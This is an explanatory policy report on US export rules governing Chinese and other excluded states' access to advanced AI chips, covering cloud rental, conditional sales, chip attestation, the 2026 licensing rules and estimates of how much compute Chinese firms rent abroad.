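# Conditional access to AI compute for China and other excluded states: cloud rental, attested use and usage licences

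## What is conditional access to compute, and who would receive it?

Conditional access to compute is the use of computing power for artificial intelligence on stated terms, where someone checks that the user complies and the supplier can end access if the user does not. "Compute" means the processing power itself, as distinct from the chips that supply it. The United States refuses to sell its most advanced AI chips to China and a number of other states. Short of lifting that embargo, it could let companies from those states rent time on chips that stay elsewhere, sell them chips that report on their own use, or grant licences that lapse when the holder breaks a promise. Chinese companies already rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and since January 2026 US officials have been willing to consider selling China one class of slightly older chip under conditions.

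### Chips, training and model weights

AI models run on processors that carry out very large numbers of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Two generations of Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the policy debate. Hopper includes the H100 (2022) and the H200 (2024), and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. The H100 and H200 share the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by IFP, a Washington think tank.

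Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, they run huge quantities of text or other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, the model weights, until its predictions improve. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users' queries. The number of calculations a chip can do per second usually limits training, while the speed at which it can fetch data from memory usually limits inference.

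Training a model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Whoever holds that file can run the model on other chips in another country. A supplier that cuts off a customer's compute therefore stops future work on its own chips, but the customer can still use any trained model whose weights it holds.

Frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the day, needs thousands of chips. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, a round figure for a large model. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a single chip at full speed would need some 1,600 years. Ten thousand chips would need about two months, and longer in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Each chip handles a slice of the model or of the data and must repeatedly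 pass its results to the others, so developers buy fast links along with the chips. H200 servers join eight chips through Nvidia's fastest connection, and Blackwell systems join 72. Slower networks then connect the servers into a cluster.

IFP puts the Colossus fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI in June 2025 at 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips. By contrast, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers that enough to fine-tune (adjust) an existing frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too little to train a new one. That may overstate the gap, because INF Tech had about a fiftieth of Colossus's processing power by IFP's 8-bit ratings, and a customer can make up for some missing chips by running the others for longer. But a training run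 that used all of Colossus would take INF Tech about fifty times as long, and few companies could stay competitive at that pace.

### How export rules measure a chip

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP: the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Bit length is the amount of memory that each number occupies. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them, and the multiplication is there to put different formats on one scale. For the H100:

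1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the same chip manages about half as many operations, and its score comes out the same.

Nvidia's H100 product page gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second rather than 1,979, but marks the number with an asterisk. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and that the rating without it is half as high. Export rules use the lower, "dense" rating. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* works through the example of a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, which performs 1,300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 20,800. The H200 falls well below the 21,000 ceiling for chips that China may now apply to buy, but it would exceed the ceiling if the rules used the sparse rating, which would give it a TPP of over 31,000.

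For a group of chips, regulators add up each chip's score, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The newest US rule sets its threshold for a data centre at 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H100s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

TPP is a rough measure. It doesn't measure memory, so the H100 and H200 score the same even though Nvidia reports up to twice the inference performance from the H200. IFP notes that comparing chip generations is also a problem. A Blackwell GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, giving a TPP of 40,000 or 60,000 depending on the format. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer that was making full use of the 4-bit speed in training, so the higher score overstated the newer chip's advantage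 in training.

### The excluded states

The embargo dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, imposed controls on advanced chips for China. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the purpose as military, saying that China wanted such chips for surveillance and for AI that could improve the design of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. This second rule, issued in October 2023, set a "presumption of denial" for Macau and every state in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. The group includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places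 also needs a licence for the chips, wherever it wants to install them.

For China the wall now has a door in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), here called the January 2026 rule, moved exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The other arms-embargoed states got no such concession. In November 2026 the government tightened a different part of the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, requires licences for overseas data centres that supply significant compute to companies from excluded states. (The text of that rule speaks of "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier ones had "AI"; an executive order made the substitution official.)

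The customers in excluded states are mostly companies. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology groups, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. All three have commercial uses for the compute, but Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. A supplier considering an application from a Chinese start-up has to ask who else might use the compute, which is often hard to find out. Nearly all the evidence comes from China, because there is hardly any comparable market to study in Iran or North Korea.

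### Four ways to supply compute

Besides an embargo, a supplier has four broad options, which differ mainly in where the chip is located and how much the supplier can still do after signing the deal.

| Arrangement | Who holds the chip | Who can see its use | Can the supplier withdraw access? | What the user keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sale | The buyer | Only the buyer | No; it can only refuse later sales | The chips, and all weights and results |
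| Sale with conditions | The buyer | The buyer; the supplier's government knows what the buyer declares and what checks turn up | Not for chips already delivered; it can refuse further licences | The chips, and all weights and results, subject to promises about their use |
| Remote rental | The host, meaning the company that runs the data centre | The host, if it chooses to look | Yes, at any time the contract or the law allows | Weights and results copied out before the cut-off; no chips |
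| Ownership with attestation or a usage licence | The excluded state or its companies | The verifier, meaning the party that checks the chip's reports | Only if the chip needs renewed permission to run | The weights and results, and chips that may no longer work |

The January 2026 rule is a working example of conditional sale. Among other things, an exporter must show that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's security, and list intended remote users from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission. An independent American laboratory tests the chips before they leave the country. After that, the Bureau may use any method to verify the exporter's statements, but the chips are in China and contain nothing that sends information back to it.

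With remote rental, the tenant never has physical access to the hardware, and the host can switch the service off. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor the computing jobs their customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. An American company with a data centre in Virginia answers directly to US authorities, while a Malaysian or Japanese operator answers first to its own government. Tan thinks it likely that Chinese companies rent in third countries for this reason.

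The last row of the table covers two mechanisms that proposals sometimes conflate. In remote attestation, the chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which hardware and software it is running, and sends it to a verifier, who can confirm from the signature that it came from a genuine chip. This process does not stop the chip from working. Under a usage licence enforced by the hardware, the chip periodically needs a new signed permit and shuts down or slows if none arrives. In either case, the owner physically possesses the chip and can spend as long as it wants trying to tamper with it. No supplier has yet offered an excluded state chips on these terms at scale, so this row describes proposals, whereas the other three describe trade that has taken place.

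The final column shows the most awkward problem for supporters of conditional access, which is that a tenant who trains a model in March and loses access in April still has the model. A contract can forbid the tenant to take the weights away, but the host would have to block copying for the ban to work.

### Three aims that proposals mix

People who favour conditions on access to compute often have different aims. Some want to earn revenue while keeping leverage. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, advocates rental because it brings in money and lets the supplier stop the service if relations sour. Others want to keep advanced compute out of military hands. They include Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman behind a bill to bring remote access under export controls, who has called cloud rental the "weakest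 link" in the present system. A third aim is to obtain commitments on AI safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophic accidents and misuse. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies grant access to chips and cloud computing to states that regulate frontier AI, and cut off those that do not comply.

A supplier needs different information for each aim. To earn revenue, it needs little more than a customer who pays. To block military use, it must know who the customer is, who owns or controls the customer and what the compute is for. To check safety commitments, it needs even more information, because a civilian company with no military ties can still build a dangerous model. The supplier would want to know whether a large training run took place and how the resulting model behaved in tests. A signed report from a chip can at best help show whether the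 run took place.

They also lead to different decisions about the same customer. If a Chinese company wants compute to recommend products to online shoppers, neither a seller nor a safety regulator would have much reason to object, and the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security. If the company instead wants to train a frontier model to sell to businesses, a supplier interested in revenue would consider it an excellent customer. Lawler's side would refuse it because an army could also use the model. Under O'Keefe's scheme, the decision would depend first on whether the company's government had joined and enforced the safety rules, and he leaves open whether a state like China could join at all.

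Another difficulty is that a government can use the same threat as leverage only once. Tan describes how the Trump administration suspended newly expanded export controls partly in return for continued access to Chinese rare earths, minerals that American industry needs. A government that trades chip access for minerals will find it awkward to withdraw that access later over a missed safety test, since China could respond by withholding the minerals.

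## What does US law allow today?

US export regulations apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a formal statement of how it interprets its regulations, that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside them. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that sends data to a server in Malaysia and gets a result back receives no chip, so under this interpretation the host exports nothing. The Bureau similarly concluded that an American company could let foreigners run a controlled program on its US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

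The opinion was still in force when the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China in October 2022. For the next four years, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could lawfully rent one. A rule issued in January 2026 made it easier to sell some chips to China, and another issued that November made it harder to rent any chips to China.

### The January 2026 rule: selling H200-class chips

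Under the January rule, officials consider applications to export certain chips to China or Macau on their merits, whereas before they presumed denial. To qualify, an applicant must file a set of certifications or undertake to supply them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies. Officials can also refuse a complete application. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

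A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory chips, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit covers memory performance, which TPP does not measure. AMD's MI325X is one per cent below the TPP limit, while a B200, at about 36,000, exceeds it. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot qualify by designing a new chip for China just under the limits.

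Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from making similar or better chips for US customers. Exports of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted in TPP from the day the product first went on sale. If US customers had bought 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, China and Macau together could receive up to 200,000. Each product has its own allowance, so sales of the H200 do not reduce the allowance for the MI325X. A product's allowance stops growing once US customers switch to newer chips.

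Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal, and the Bureau can disqualify it at any time. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China. Officials still apply a presumption of denial to chips shipped to China from a third country. The laboratory checks that the chip's speed, memory and connections match the exporter's description. This can expose an exporter that understates a chip's performance, but it does not restrict what the buyer does later.

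The remaining conditions concern the people who will use the chips:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no such user will get remote access to them.
- The buyer must describe its know-your-customer procedures (KYC, the checks by which a provider establishes who its customers are) and its physical security. The exporter passes the descriptions to the Bureau.
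- The exporter must list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, any of eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass model weights trained on them to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless the Bureau agrees. Nor may it give a prohibited user remote access to "any algorithm trained on" them.

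The last of these is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to comply with. Read literally, it requires a Chinese cloud company that trains a chatbot on H200s to keep the Chinese army from using the chatbot, even through an ordinary account. The exporter, usually an American company, has to vouch for this based on what its Chinese customer reports.

None of the conditions commits the buyer to AI safety measures. A buyer does not have to limit the size of its training runs, test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or report an accident. The ban on weapons work comes closest, but it concerns what the user intends. A civilian company could train a model that helps strangers make a pathogen and still meet every term of its licence.

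### The November 2026 rule: renting from abroad

The November rule restricts rental indirectly, through an "end-use control", a licence requirement that depends on what someone will do with a product. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to a company from an excluded state. The Bureau did not declare rental itself to be an export, which would have contradicted its own opinion. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

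"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a supplier's deliberate failure to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the excluded states directly or indirectly own or control them. A supplier that ships 5,000 chips to a new Malaysian company with one large unnamed client would have trouble claiming that it lacked knowledge.

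A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the German subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered. A start-up with its head office in Singapore and most of its engineers and investors in China may fall outside the test, although its host would have to look into its ownership. The rule also covers compute that the data centre provides indirectly, such as through a reseller.

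The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. A host that bought its chips for local customers and later switches them to a Chinese tenant needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster explains. US rules ordinarily do not cover a foreign-made product if American content makes up only a small share of its value. That exception does not apply here, so a host cannot avoid the requirement by buying servers assembled abroad around American chips. The Bureau also kept an older rule that puts advanced chips made abroad with US technology under US jurisdiction anywhere in the world.

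Hosts of rentals already under way have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. A host that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that the Bureau's main threat against an existing service is to block the host from getting more chips. That is serious for a company that has to replace its chips every few years, but less so for one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

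The legality of the earlier rentals is now in dispute. The Bureau calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and writes that exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in the excluded states. If "for" includes chips that a Malaysian host bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some past deals broke the law. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Hosts would presumably rely first on the 2009 opinion to defend themselves.

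Under the exemption for commercial recommender systems, ByteDance could rent any number of chips in Thailand to rank social media videos. The same chips could also train a language model, so a host that relies on the exemption has to know which its tenant is doing. The January rule required information about who the users were, but this exemption depends on what they run, which most hosts say they do not inspect.

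The Bureau says only, in one sentence of the preamble, that officials will review applications case by case. The January rule at least told applicants what to certify, but a host in Japan that applies now cannot tell whether officials will give most weight to the tenant's military ties, the number of chips or the state of trade talks with Beijing.

There is reason to think that trade talks will influence how the Commerce Department handles applications. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow said they had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written, as Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026)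 reports. The week before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

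China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November by threatening countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau will take public comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be among the main subjects of those comments.

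### The five added countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the November rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. The Bureau considers diversion (onward smuggling or resale to a forbidden buyer) more likely than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export system.

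Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia without a licence for the destination. It still needs a licence under the end-use control if it provides Chinese tenants with more than the threshold amount of compute. Japan is not on the list, so only the end-use control applies to the Japanese provider that agreed to supply Tencent with 15,000 B200s.

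The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers, with different limits on how much compute each could import. It would also have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, under a new category called 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the repeal changed little in practice, but it left no US export category specifically for model weights. A Chinese company that lawfully trains a model on rented chips in Japan can copy the weights to Shanghai, unless its contract or its host's licence forbids it.

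### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The threshold for a significant volume, 12,000,000 TPP, equals about 760 H100s. For B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the number is:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

To find out how much training this allows, divide by the bit length. At 16 bits, a common choice for training, 12,000,000 TPP comes to 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. To allow for the time that chips spend waiting for data, assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed:

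7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training at 8 bits would double the figure. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the round number for a large model in the previous section, would take a cluster of this size more than ten years at 16 bits, or about five at 8 bits. The rentals on record are far above the threshold:

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in 90 days (16 bits, 40% utilisation) |
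|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

(The table counts each of INF Tech's chips as a B200.)

Tencent's cluster could finish the 10²⁶ run in about three months. If its chips are in one data centre, or in several linked ones, the host now needs a licence unless Tencent uses them for recommendations. INF Tech's host in Indonesia also needs a licence. The end-use control will not affect a university spin-off that rents a hundred chips to adjust an open model.

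The threshold limits how much compute a host provides at one time, but not for how long. A tenant that stays just below it for a year can perform close to 10²⁵ operations, more than half of what INF Tech's cluster could do in 90 days. A company willing to wait can therefore do a lot of work without anyone applying for a licence, though its models will come out later than its competitors'.

A tenant might also try to divide its rental among several hosts. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster defines as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should catch an operator that splits one training cluster between two neighbouring buildings. Ten unconnected companies that each rent 700 H100s to the same tenant look harder to catch. The tenant would struggle to train a single large model that way,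 because chips in training have to exchange results constantly. It could easily run a finished model, because any of the ten sites can handle a user's query separately. The threshold therefore restricts training more than inference, although the rule's stated purpose covers both.

The Bureau also leaves unclear whose use counts towards the total. In one place it refers to compute for "an entity" from an excluded state, and in others to compute for "companies". A host with twenty small Chinese tenants, each renting 50 H100s, needs a licence if officials add up the use of all such customers, but not if they count each tenant separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest, which would be sensible under either reading.

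### Rental inside the United States

A Chinese company that wants to rent 10,000 B200s in Virginia appears to need no licence, and neither does its host. The end-use control, although it refers to data centres "wherever located", applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American operator that buys chips for a building in Virginia does none of these. The Bureau describes the control as one on overseas data centres, and the surviving part of the 2009 opinion covers this case. Americans still need a licence to knowingly provide support, including services, for foreign military-intelligence work or the development of weapons of mass destruction.

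Oddly, this restricts rental in countries where the government knows least about the customer and leaves it free at home, where the government could send an inspector or a court order the same day. Supporters of rental as a form of leverage might welcome that, because it pushes Chinese demand towards hosts that US authorities control. But Chinese companies seem to have gone to Southeast Asia and Japan partly to avoid those authorities, so banning rental there will not necessarily bring them to US data centres.

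| What a Chinese company wants | Is a licence needed? | How officials review it |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| H200-class chips in China, shipped from the United States | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter makes the certifications |
| Its own advanced chips in a third country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Rental above 12 million TPP in a third country | Yes, for whoever supplies or reassigns the chips | Case by case |
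| The same rental for a commercial recommender system | Not under the end-use control | – |
| Rental in the United States | Apparently not | – |

US law treats the very similar arrangements in the third and fourth rows differently. If ByteDance applies to own B200s in a Japanese data centre, officials start with a presumption of refusal. They are formally supposed to have no such presumption if a Japanese company owns the same chips and rents them to ByteDance. US law therefore already leans towards renting over selling for the newest chips.

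Congress could close the domestic gap. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind both rules, authorises the government to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to that list, so the Bureau could control rentals directly rather than through the chips. ABC News reported in mid-November 2026 that the House had passed the bill. It was not yet law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless the Senate also passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Senators have been pursuing other measures, including bills to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and to have the Commerce Department track where chips are.

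If the bill passed, the Bureau could require licences for remote access and grant them with conditions. This would not amount to a ban, and the effect on Chinese tenants would depend on how the Bureau used the power.

### What a licensing officer could already require

The November rule does not prevent officials from approving a rental with conditions. The Bureau routinely attaches conditions to export licences, and it can suspend or revoke a licence. Applicants who find the conditions unreasonable have little recourse, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge regulators in court.

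Suppose the Japanese host applies to keep serving Tencent. An officer could copy several terms from the January rule. The host would have to name every tenant and its ultimate parent, describe how it screens them, and keep weights trained on the chips from anyone not named in the application. The officer could add monthly reports, which the Bureau already expects for American companies' chips in the five listed countries. A cap on the tenant's total TPP and an expiry date would be simple to write. So would a restriction to certain kinds of work, since the recommender exemption shows the Bureau is prepared to distinguish between uses.

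Safety commitments would be a bigger step, though perhaps not a very big one. In the preamble to the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the control by the danger that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. An officer could argue on the same grounds that a tenant should report any training run above a certain size and let an outside body test whether the resulting model could help in these ways. The argument is weaker for safety concerns with no obvious link to national security, such as whether a model deceives its users.

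Such terms would bind the licence holder, here a Japanese company, and would reach Tencent only through its contract with that company. The officer would also have to rely largely on the host's account of what its tenant was doing. The Bureau can set conditions only where someone needs a licence. In Malaysia or Singapore, where almost every shipment to a non-American company now requires one, an officer could impose terms on quite small rentals. But a host in Virginia with 10,000 chips and a Chinese tenant needs no licence, so the Bureau can't set conditions on the rental.

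## Is renting compute better for the supplier than selling chips?

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip with reduced processing power that Nvidia had designed to meet export rules. In the same week RAND proposed rental as a better bargain. Its commentary relies on five premises:

- A seller cannot get a chip back, and does not know who uses it or for what.
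- A host can shut off rented compute at any stage, for instance if relations worsen.
- Rental contracts come up for renewal, and each renewal is a chance to negotiate. A buyer of chips returns only every three to four years.
- A host can check its customers for military ties, and they will find it harder to pass on compute than to pass on chips.
- American industry earns twice, because Nvidia sells the chip to a cloud company, which then charges the Chinese customer for using it.

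The commentary's examples of hosts are Amazon and Microsoft. But many of the Chinese rentals that journalists have uncovered are with non-American companies, which affects all the premises.

### Rentals on record

The trade grew after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. Alibaba and ByteDance then moved more of their language-model training to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by TechSpot. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is small for this market. The cluster Tencent rents from a Japanese provider has more than six times as many chips. ByteDance has arranged to use 36,000 Blackwell chips through Aolani, a cloud company in Malaysia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* values the deal at $2.5 billion. If those chips are all B200s, they have the processing power of about 82,000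 H100s. Nvidia had no objection, and told Tom's Hardware that its staff clear every cloud partner before that partner receives any hardware.

American companies also compete for this business. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese customers, including start-ups. Oracle's work for ByteDance made Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the world's second-largest AI hub, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025).

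### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese companies, so researchers have to estimate it. They usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, more than a third of the 2.8 million it attributes to China in total. It lists known clusters, gives each a range of plausible sizes, and adds a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. In a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value from each range and added up the results, most totals fell between 600,000 and 1.8 million. That spread reflects guesses about the inputs, above all the size of Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor, so it is much less reliable than an opinion poll's margin of error.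 ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

In a second article under the same title, ChinaTalk tried to check the total by starting from demand. It estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and model training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, which again gives 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because assuming 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million and 30 per cent 1.9 million. The method also does not show how much of the compute is abroad.

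In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) instead estimates upper and lower limits on the amount Chinese companies rent. The main American chip designers sold 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use, along with some smaller items, leaves 9 million. This is all the compute available to rent worldwide, so Chinese companies cannot be renting more. The lower limit, 670,000, is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

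A more recent estimate, from IFP in October 2026, attributes 24 per cent of Chinese AI compute to remote access and 22 per cent to smuggled chips, according to a Korean news report, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). IFP expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later if earlier trends continued. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent that growth.

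Three of these figures lie between 670,000 and about a million, but they draw on many of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. They suggest that renting is at least as large a channel as smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. Such delays would seriously hinder a training run spread over many data centres, but Alibaba and ByteDance evidently train on clusters in Southeast Asia.

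### Can the supplier really cut off access?

RAND is right that sold chips are hard to recover, but the same problem arises when a Chinese company rents from a Malaysian host, because Nvidia has first sold the chips to that host or its supplier. The host then has the chips in its own building and may send them elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that in late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive US goods.

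The November rule is the first large test of cutting off rented compute, and its early effects are considerable. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). 정 relays reports that Z.AI, a Beijing developer, is struggling to finish a model due in November, and that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to over a year if it loses foreign compute. DAMAC, an Emirati company that has supplied Alibaba with Nvidia compute, dropped a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

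However, the cut-off is slow. Existing hosts have 90 days to get a licence, which would be about enough time for Tencent to finish a large training run and take the weights home. Chinese companies also had some warning. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes companies contacting data centres to reserve capacity in the week before the rule came out, though Reuters' only sources were three unnamed people. A host in Virginia could end a contract the same day if the US government had the power to order it, but with a host in Malaysia, Washington has to rely mainly on the host's need for more chips.

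### Leverage and long contracts

The evidence counts against the premise about renewals. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. By RAND's own figure, buyers replace their chips every three to four years, so these tenants would renegotiate less often than buyers do. Tenants also negotiate renewals with the host, which may have borrowed heavily to build a data centre for one large tenant. Such a host will want to keep that tenant, whatever the US government would like it to demand.

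A government can override a private contract, as the United States has just done. Tan objects that it can do this only once. If it cuts off Chinese tenants while their models pose little danger, it gives up the chance to cut them off later, when the models are more dangerous, and China will have used the time to find other compute. The cut-off also invites retaliation. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths were partly a response to an extension of US export controls, and China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs.

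The best reply is that officials can adjust access by degrees. They could license a rental for six months at a time, lower the permitted number of chips if the tenant breaks a condition, and raise it again later. The November rule makes this possible for large rentals abroad. Six-month licences would give the United States the frequent renewals that RAND wanted and that commercial contracts have not provided. Tan adds that the legal power to restrict cloud access could help in negotiations even if it is never used. But that works only while Beijing believes the United States would accept the retaliation.

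### Monitoring and intelligence

The US record on monitoring rented compute is poor so far. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, almost four years after the chip embargo began, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. Three months later, the Bureau announced its rule without saying how much compute Chinese companies rent, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026). A host can know who its customer is without ever telling the US government. Officials may know more than they publish, but there is little sign that four years of legal rental gave the Commerce Department a clear view of the market.

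Some people see a larger benefit in letting American intelligence agencies learn about Chinese AI from the companies that host it. Tan points to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. A provider's records would show how many chips a Chinese developer used and for how long, and so roughly how large its training runs were. Closer inspection could show how capable its models were before their release. If the chips were in China, the agencies would have to get this information by other means, such as spying on the developer itself.

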